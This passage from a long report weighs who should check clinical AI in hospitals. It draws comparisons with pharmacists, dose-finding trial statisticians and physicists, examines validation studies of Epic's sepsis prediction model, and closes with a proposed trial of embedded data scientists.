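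The first drop is large. The second is harder to attribute to the ward rounds, because errors had already fallen from 348 to 274 between the first and second parts of the review stage. The researchers think the team was learning from the pharmacist, and that learning might have continued without the rounds.

Other evidence suggests that it helps to have pharmacists present when doctors make decisions. In an Australian hospital, *The impact of a pharmacist on post-take ward round prescribing* compared 130 patients seen on rounds with a senior pharmacist to 130 earlier patients with only the usual ward pharmacy service. More of the patients seen with the senior pharmacist had their drugs changed to more appropriate ones. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* reports that doctors at a Taiwanese hospital accepted 89% of pharmacists' face-to-face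 recommendations, compared with 65% of earlier written ones.

By contrast, clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. The comparison is loose because the alerts and the pharmacists' advice concern different problems. Unlike an alert, though, a pharmacist can leave out trivial problems and answer a doctor's objections. The acceptance rates also show that the doctor can reject the pharmacist's advice on a ward round. A pharmacist has more power over an order that needs her approval, because she can hold it and ask the doctor to change it. The pharmacist in the Septra overdose did this with the original order, then approved the far more dangerous one that replaced it.

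Before-and-after studies like the Taiwanese one need careful interpretation. Average hospital stays fell by 11 days, but patients spent only 1.7 fewer days on intravenous antibiotics, so something other than shorter intravenous treatment probably accounts for most of the drop.

There is less evidence that pharmacists reduce harm by adjusting doses to drug levels in the blood. The Würzburg study of pharmacist-run vancomycin software, for example, did not clearly show less kidney injury. The ward-round studies mostly measured how well pharmacists caught doctors' mistakes, and a pharmacist might be less likely to question a dose from software that she trusts or runs herself.

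### A model that proposes the next dose

An early (phase I) cancer trial usually aims to find the maximum tolerated dose of a new drug. This is the dose at which an agreed share of patients, often 20% to 35%, would have side effects severe enough to limit treatment. Too low a dose may not work, and too high a dose could seriously harm the patients in the trial.

Most trials use a rule called 3+3, under which three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has severe toxicity, the next three receive a higher dose. If one patient has severe toxicity, three more receive the same dose, and the trial moves to the higher dose only if none of them has severe toxicity. Once two patients at a dose have severe toxicity, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

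The rule is easy to follow but unreliable, because it uses so few patients. If 30% of patients would have severe toxicity at a dose, the trial moves above that dose 49% of the time. The rule also ignores what happened at other doses.

The continual reassessment method uses results from every dose. Before the trial, clinicians guess the risk of severe toxicity at each dose, and the model then adjusts all the guesses together. In one common version,

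risk of toxicity at dose *d* = s_d^exp(a)

Here s_d is the clinicians' guess for dose *d*, and exp(a) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power *a*. When *a* is 0, the guesses stay the same. A negative value means that every dose is estimated to be more toxic than the clinicians expected, and a positive value means less toxic.

An invented trial with four doses and a target risk of 30% shows how the update works. For simplicity, *a* can take only three values.

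| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More toxic than expected (a = −0.5)** | 16% | 32% | 48% | 66% |
| **As expected (a = 0)** | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| **Less toxic than expected (a = 0.5)** | 1% | 4% | 14% | 32% |

Suppose the statistician starts by treating the three values as equally likely. Three patients receive dose 2, and one has severe toxicity. If *p* is the risk at dose 2, the chance of that result is 3 × *p* × (1 − *p*)², which is 0.444 in the first row, 0.325 in the second and 0.120 in the third. Dividing each by their total, 0.889, gives new probabilities of 49.9%, 36.6% and 13.5%.

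The statistician then averages the risks for each dose, using these probabilities as weights. For dose 3,

0.499 × 48% + 0.366 × 30% + 0.135 × 14% = 37%

The same calculation gives 10% for dose 1, 22% for dose 2 and 55% for dose 4. Dose 3 is narrowly the closest to the 30% target, so the model recommends moving up even though one of the three patients had severe toxicity. A more cautious version, which never chooses a dose with an estimated risk above the target, would keep the next patients at dose 2, as would the 3+3 rule.

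If two of the three patients had severe toxicity, the 3+3 rule would stop the trial and choose dose 1. The model would still recommend dose 2, with an estimated risk of 28%. The three values of *a* limit its estimate for that dose to at most 32%. Statisticians use a much wider range of values in a real trial, but poor assumptions can still lead the model to recommend a dose that looks reckless.

*Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) describes a trial in which the initial assumptions pointed to the tenth dose as the right one. When two patients at the seventh dose both had severe toxicity, the model recommended moving up to the ninth. The researchers paused the trial, replaced the model with a more flexible one and gave more weight to avoiding toxicity. The revised model recommended the sixth dose.

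### When the committee disagrees with the model

Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) explain in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* that the statistician updates the model and reports its recommended dose and the estimated risk at each dose. A committee that includes clinicians then decides the next dose, and it can accept the recommendation or choose another.

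The committee may know about problems that the model leaves out. Many lung cancer patients have trouble swallowing during radiotherapy, so researchers often don't count this as a toxicity that limits the dose. But if every patient at a given dose developed it, a committee could reasonably decide that the dose was too high, according to *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method*.

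Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial in which the investigators overruled the model. After three patients took the lowest dose, 0.5 mg per square metre of body surface per day, without severe toxicity, the model recommended jumping to the highest, 6 mg. The investigators chose 3 mg. The final dose was 5 mg. The model's final estimate of the risk of severe toxicity at 6 mg was 53%, well above the target of 33%, so the investigators' caution looks sensible.

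In a second trial, the committee changed the data instead. After a patient had severe toxicity at 4,800 nanograms per kilogram, the committee reviewed an earlier patient's side effect and decided it should not have counted, because it had cleared up the same day. It then gave the next patient 5,600 nanograms, a dose with a revised estimated risk of 21%, close to the target of 20%. A record of how often committees reject the model's recommendation would not include this kind of decision.

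These cases show that committees use their power to depart from the model, but they don't show how often. Investigators using the 3+3 rule depart from it too. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* describes a trial whose investigators repeatedly broke the rule, at one point raising the dose after a patient had severe toxicity and at another lowering it after a group of patients had none.

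### Why the simpler rule persists

In simulations, the continual reassessment method has repeatedly chosen the right dose more often than the 3+3 design. Yet *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that 3+3 still accounted for about 74% of phase I cancer trials in a review covering 2020 to 2022, down from 88% in an earlier review.

*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 79 clinicians, statisticians and other trial staff about the obstacles to using these designs. The most common were a lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for the 3+3 design (53%) and limited resources for designing a study before it had funding (50%). Only 40% of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

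Some reluctance to use the model is reasonable, because the team has to enter results promptly and analyse them after each group of patients, and some respondents had run model-based trials that were slower or larger than they expected. But Love and colleagues also find that clinicians worry that they can't overrule the model, although the leukaemia trial shows that they can. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) lists the same worry, along with the complaint that the model is a "black box".

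To address both concerns, the method's supporters recommend that, before the trial starts, the statistician list the dose the model would recommend after every possible set of results in the first few groups of patients. Clinicians can then spot any recommendation they would never accept, and the statistician can adjust the model before anyone receives a dose.

### Statisticians on data monitoring committees

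In larger trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results at planned intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. The committee needs statistical expertise because checking the results repeatedly makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests for a difference five times, each at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding one. The statistician sets stricter thresholds for the early checks to reduce this risk.

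A hospital that checks its software's performance every month may replace a sound model if it reacts to every bad month, but waiting for certainty may leave patients exposed to a failing one.

### Where the comparison with hospital AI breaks down

Physicists, pharmacists and trial statisticians each have a defined task, relevant training and a recognised point at which to object. Formal rules support some of this work but don't guarantee that it happens. Panama's regulations, for example, already required a quality assurance programme for radiotherapy. The regulator had been asking the institute for its procedures since 1997, and began disciplinary action in October 2000, two months after the physicists changed how they entered blocks.

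The three roles also depend on being able to check a result against something else. This is much harder for some hospital AI.

| | What a specialist can check against | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiotherapy** | A hand calculation, or a dose measured in water | A prescription that is wrong for the patient |
| **Drug dosing** | Published dose limits, or the level in the patient's blood | A target that is wrong for the patient |
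| **Early drug trials** | Side effects in the patients treated so far | Harm that appears later |
| **AI dosing for sepsis** | Doctors' opinions, which often differ, or another model | A mistake that both models learned from similar records |

If a radiotherapy beam is set to deliver twice the prescribed dose, a physicist can prove it. A data scientist who doubts a vasopressor recommendation can confirm that the software ran correctly and received the right blood pressure reading, but can't calculate the dose that would save the patient.

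Physicists and trial committees also have more time for each decision. A physicist can check a radiotherapy plan once, before 20 or more sessions. The leukaemia trial treated 18 patients in groups of three, so its committee had few decisions to make. Software that recommends a sepsis dose every four hours for ten patients produces 60 recommendations a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take ten hours, and the urgent doses could not wait for a check.

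A specialist could instead test the model periodically and leave individual doses to clinicians. But a clinical model can become less accurate as patients, treatments or record-keeping change (model drift), so a model that passes one year may fail the next. The specialist would also have to watch how staff use the software, which the auditors in Panama did not do.

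## Whether clinical teams need their own data scientists

Physicists check radiotherapy plans and pharmacists check prescriptions, but hospitals have not settled who should check AI. Candidates include a new kind of doctor and an embedded data scientist, meaning a statistician or data scientist who works within a clinical team rather than in a separate research or IT department.

Whether a clinical team needs its own data scientist depends on the job, and many proposals conflate three different ones. The first is helping a clinician interpret a single patient's result. The second is testing models for the whole hospital, before and after staff start using them. The third is building new tools with the clinicians who will use them. These jobs take very different amounts of labour. One test of a model can inform the care of every patient it scores, whereas an adviser on individual patients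 has to be available whenever a clinician has a question.

### A consultant, a physician and a department

In *The algorithmic consultant* (2025), Marwaha, Yuan et al. propose a physician specialist who would advise colleagues on choosing and interpreting clinical models. They base the role on the clinical pharmacist, who advises on particular patients and helps manage the hospital's formulary, the list of drugs its doctors can prescribe.

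At the bedside, the consultant would compare the patient with those in the model's training data, then help the doctor allow for the model's weaknesses. Suppose a model estimates a 90-year-old's risk of dying after an operation at 8%, but its training data included hardly any patients over 80. The consultant would warn the surgeon that the figure is close to a guess at that age. For the hospital as a whole, the consultant would vet new models, restrict them to suitable patients and users, monitor their accuracy, and retrain or withdraw any that deteriorate. Marwaha and colleagues propose training doctors for this role through existing fellowships in clinical informatics, the specialty that covers health information systems.

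Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, make a similar case for a "clinical AI physician". This doctor would need to judge whether a model's test results apply to other patients, watch for model drift, manage updates and explain risks to patients and colleagues. The role would not require writing code. Their example is a physician choosing between lung cancer models, one of which works best with genetic data, another with scans, and another in certain groups of patients.

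If a hospital knew which model suited which patients, it could build that rule into its software, and most doctors would never need to ask a consultant which model to use. A consultant would still be useful for patients who fit no rule, and the number of such patients would largely determine whether the hospital needs one on call.

An earlier paper, *The clinical artificial intelligence department* (Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues, 2020), proposed a whole department for AI. It cites the University of Pennsylvania, where informal work with surgeons on early X-rays grew into a department of radiology. The AI department would share control of the hospital's data, train staff and test each model before clinicians used it. It would test the model first on recent data the model had not seen, then on current patients without putting it into use. According to Medical Xpress' *Physicians urge hospitals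 to become 'artificial intelligence ready'* (2020), Stone conceded that clinicians might find such departments unnecessary "or, frankly, crazy", but said that starting early would be better than having to repair a flawed system later.

Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, would give such departments still more responsibility. National regulators would oversee the riskiest systems and those designed for nationwide use, and local health systems would oversee the rest. But they accept that this is not yet feasible. Among other gaps, hospitals usually know exactly which patients received a new drug, but often don't know which patients' care an algorithm influenced. Without that record, even a good data scientist would struggle to tell whether a model had harmed anyone.

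These papers argue for their proposals but do not test them. Mahajan and Bates also accept that people without medical training can design and validate models. They want a physician because physicians understand how a model's output fits with a patient's condition and preferences. That is a good reason to want a physician's advice about an individual patient, but a weaker reason to require a medical degree for comparing a model's scores with hospital records.

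### Data scientists on ward rounds, and a central team

In 2019, five data scientists and software engineers joined cardiologists on daily rounds and in operating rooms at the Mayo Clinic, according to Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic's plan to fix health care AI*, which summarises a STAT News report. One of them, Zachi Attia, watched doctors put stents into arteries and dissected cadavers to learn the heart's anatomy. He said being there let him show physicians examples from the data, ask what they thought was happening, and improve the algorithm.

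The Mayo team published more than two dozen studies in three years. In one, an algorithm was 80% accurate at identifying patients with atrial fibrillation from electrocardiograms recorded while their heartbeats were normal. There was no similar team working at a distance for comparison, so it is unclear from this record how much the ward rounds contributed to the team's productivity.

Another Mayo algorithm identified patients with a weak heart pump in 86% of cases. When the researchers started a randomised trial with primary care doctors, the algorithm also flagged people the doctors already knew were ill, including some in hospice care. The cost of follow-up tests was also a problem. The data scientists had learned from cardiologists, but primary care doctors see different patients and face different constraints. A tool developed closely with one clinical team may therefore not suit another.

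Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, lists 18 people on its clinical data science team. By job title, five are data scientists and six are engineers. The others include two physicians and managers for projects, products and AI governance. The team has built a platform that processes clinical data in real time. The team belongs to the hospital's technology department, so it is closer to a central service than to a group of data scientists embedded in clinical teams. Its staffing suggests that a hospital that hires one data scientist should not expect that person to build and run live tools alone.

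### What hospitals found when they tested Epic's sepsis model

The case for local testing is better documented than the case for the other two jobs. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the sepsis model included in Epic's electronic health record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

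Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That may be true, but a higher threshold could not have caught any of the missed patients, and it would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

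The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors are already concerned.

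*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic sepsis model's AUC elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore could not safely assume that the model would perform as well there as at a neighbouring hospital.

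In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

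| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Threshold that caught 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100)** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Flagged patients who had sepsis** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Sepsis cases left out of the test** | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and its results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the right threshold still varied greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. If MetroHealth had used Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would have had more false alarms.

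The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores that early. This excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.699), not 60%.

Accuracy may also look better than it is once a model is in use. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could increase its own chance of being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring.

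### A silent test before anyone sees a score

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, avoided this problem by testing the model before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe training the second version on about 250,000 past visits to the group's hospitals, then running it for almost six months in 2024. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores.

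The model's AUC over 198,494 visits was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report quite different accuracy for the same model without either making a mistake. Differences in definition also make comparisons between products unreliable. Wong and colleagues note that the developers of some other sepsis models, including TREWS and Duke University's Sepsis Watch, have reported better performance than Epic's. If those developers studied different patients or used different definitions, their figures are weak evidence that building a model is better than buying one.

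The choice of patients made an even larger difference. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from that department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. It is easy to score most of them lower than a seriously ill patient, and doing so raises the overall AUC. A ward doctor needs to tell one sick patient from another, and the model did much less well at that.

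A hospital is unlikely to get this kind of finding from a product description. An editorial that accompanied the 2021 Michigan study said that health systems "must support data scientists who can evaluate such models", according to Fierce Healthcare. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to test more complex models locally. Epic's second version is more complex than the first, but hospitals can still test it. They can measure a model's accuracy from its scores and the patients' outcomes without understanding every step of the calculation.

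But a hospital may keep using a model even after learning that it performs badly. All four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after publishing the first version's poor results, though it may have changed the threshold or the way staff responded to alerts in the meantime. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025. A data scientist's test will help patients only if somebody with authority over the software acts on the results.

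### Which hospitals test their models

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. About a quarter of all hospitals were using models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to larger systems.

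Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives higher figures, with 82% of hospitals assessing accuracy, 74% assessing bias and 79% monitoring models after launch. The question may explain some of the difference, because a hospital that had only read the vendor's results could say it had assessed a model. The figures are also self-reported, so a hospital that tested one model once might give the same answer as one that checks all its models every month.

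The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals skip testing AI, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires it. Hiring a data scientist would help with the lack of skill but add to the cost.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly, and hiring a data scientist cannot solve this. Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year and 3% develop sepsis, which gives 150 cases. If a model catches 60% of them, the hospital can estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points after a year. After one month, with 12 or 13 cases, the margin is about 27 points. For many months, staff could mistake even a serious decline for bad luck. Small hospitals would have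 to combine their data to notice it sooner.

### Cost, urgency and whether doctors would listen

Advice on individual patients is expensive because somebody has to be there to give it. A week has 168 hours, so a hospital would need almost five consultants working 35 hours each to provide round-the-clock cover, before allowing for holidays. Marwaha and colleagues compare the cost with that of clinical pharmacy, whose value also lies largely in preventing harm. Studies have found that prescribing errors fell after pharmacists joined a ward, but there is no comparable evidence yet for algorithmic consultants.

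Even a consultant on call would be little help with a vasopressor dose that a patient needs within minutes. Marwaha and colleagues suggest that software could scan patients' records and notify the consultant when a doctor seems to be using a model badly, much as pharmacists are notified about problematic doses. Doctors wouldn't have to ask for help, but the software would create another stream of alerts. If doctors misused a model 2% of the time, and the software caught 80% of those cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only about 14% of the consultant's alerts would involve actual misuse.

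Consulting a data scientist makes more sense when a decision can wait or applies to many patients, such as choosing a model for a cancer clinic or setting the limits within which software will adjust insulin. For sepsis alerts, Wong and colleagues suggest team discussions or checks by bedside nurses to separate true alarms from false ones. Nurses are already on the ward at night and can look at the patient.

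Another objection is that hospitals should design better software instead of hiring people to explain it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* stresses who sees a prediction, when it appears and what the clinician can do in response. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (2026), Marwaha, Choi and colleagues also argue that accurate advice is not enough, because an algorithm has to change physicians' minds when they are wrong. They suggest structured ways for doctors and algorithms to interact, so one of the main advocates of the consultant role does not see it as the only remedy.

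Good design could remove many of the questions a consultant would answer, but hospitals would still need data scientists to find out whether the design works. Researchers have tried remedies such as explanations and hidden predictions, with mixed results that a hospital could not have predicted from the screen alone. Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues (2019), in *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argue that clinicians should contribute their knowledge at every stage of design. This is easier if the data scientist works nearby.

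Mahajan and Bates argue against teaching every clinician to interpret models, because there are too many models and they are too technical, just as not every physician can interpret a biopsy. The comparison fits testing a model, which takes statistical training, better than it fits judging a dose recommendation, because a pathologist has tissue to examine, while an adviser on a sepsis dose has little information that the treating doctor lacks. Every clinician also still needs enough skill to notice a gap in a glucose trace, since no specialist will be watching it.

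Doctors might not follow the specialist's advice either. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice from another clinician. If that holds on a ward, a doctor who hears a specialist contradict the software may side with the software. However, the participants were judging written cases, and Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human labels on X-ray advice. A specialist who could explain what was wrong with the model would also be more persuasive than an unexplained second opinion.

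Specialists can also trust a model too much. The physicists in Panama were trained to check treatment times but did not check them. A data scientist who has spent two years building a tool has reasons to believe in it, and may be the only person in the hospital able to find its faults. Panch and colleagues therefore propose a separate body, similar to the committees that review research on patients, to oversee changes to models. A simpler precaution would be to have someone other than the builder run each test.

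### Other ways to staff the work

The letter *AI in Health Care* proposes that doctors board-certified in clinical informatics lead hospital AI. Many hospitals could also use pharmacists, some of whom already run vancomycin software and know when a drug level looks implausible. However, *The Critical Factors Affecting the Deployment and Scaling of Healthcare AI*, which draws on one medical centre's experience, warns that progress may be slow if statisticians or physicians do the work on top of other duties.

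A regional service could test models for many hospitals at once. *The "Ecosystem as a Service (EaaS)" approach to advance clinical artificial intelligence* describes in-house teams as expensive, which has kept clinical AI largely within major academic centres, and proposes a shared system instead. *Algor-ethics* proposes a network of local AI departments that work together as one virtual institution. Combining patients from ten small hospitals would cut the margin of error in the monthly sepsis figures above from 27 points to about 9.

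The combined figure could still hide a failure at one hospital, so the service would have to report each site's results too. It would also need somebody at each hospital to explain how staff use the software. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, based on interviews with 55 people in four European countries, found that arrangements were hard to transfer between hospitals because each was organised in its own way, and that responsibilities were often unclear.

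Vendors could do the monitoring themselves. They know their models best, and a company with hundreds of hospital customers might notice a problem before any single hospital could. But independent researchers found the first version of Epic's model much less accurate at Michigan than the company had reported, though its figures for the second version proved fairly accurate. A vendor also has a commercial interest in the result, which a hospital with no data scientist would struggle to challenge.

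No study seems to have compared these arrangements, so the table is a judgement about what each could do.

| | Advice on one patient | Testing and monitoring | Building tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded data scientist** | Limited by working hours and lack of clinical training | Strong, if the hospital has enough patients | Strong, with engineers |
| **Algorithmic consultant** | Strong for decisions that can wait | Strong, if trained in statistics | Can say what clinicians need |
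| **Trained pharmacist or informatician** | Strong for familiar drugs or software | Limited by time | Can say what clinicians need |
| **Regional service** | Too distant for urgent decisions | Strong, because it combines patients | Weak link to any one ward |
| **Vendor** | Little | Broad data, but a conflict of interest | Its own products only |

A large hospital could reasonably employ data scientists to test its models and leave urgent advice to nurses, doctors and pharmacists. A small hospital would probably do better to share a testing service and name one employee who can switch off a model. Neither needs a data scientist on every ward round, unless it is building tools or better evidence appears.

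### A trial that could answer the question

No controlled study appears to have measured whether an embedded data scientist improves clinicians' decisions or patients' health. The closest research concerns embedded researchers, who work within an organisation and study its problems. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement* explains that because these researchers know the organisation, their work can be more relevant to staff, and they can raise problems informally. *Training an Embedded Workforce to Realize Health System Impacts* adds that they could help health systems explore the value of AI. But *Relational aspects of building capacity in economic evaluation* cites a review which found that this literature mostly describes general principles and seldom examines which parts of a scheme matter.

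A trial could randomly assign wards to three groups. In the first, a data scientist would join the daily round. In the second, a pharmacist with extra training in the software would join it for the same number of hours. The third would carry on as usual. All three groups would use the same dosing software, which the same central team had tested, so that any difference came from the help on the ward. Without the pharmacist group, researchers could not tell whether a benefit came from statistical skill or from having one more person pay attention to doses.

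To measure responses to wrong advice safely, the researchers could plant wrong doses for fictional patients. Suppose clinicians usually accept half of the wrong doses, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 35%. The number of wrong doses needed in each group, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² = about 167

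Clinicians on the same ward tend to behave alike, so each extra dose on a ward adds less information than a dose on a new one. With 20 wrong doses per ward and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 325. That would require 17 wards per group, or 51 in all, spread over several hospitals.

The researchers would also have to count how often clinicians changed correct doses. For insulin, they could measure patients' time in the target glucose range and episodes of low glucose. Deaths would be much harder to study, because detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients per group, and more after allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward.
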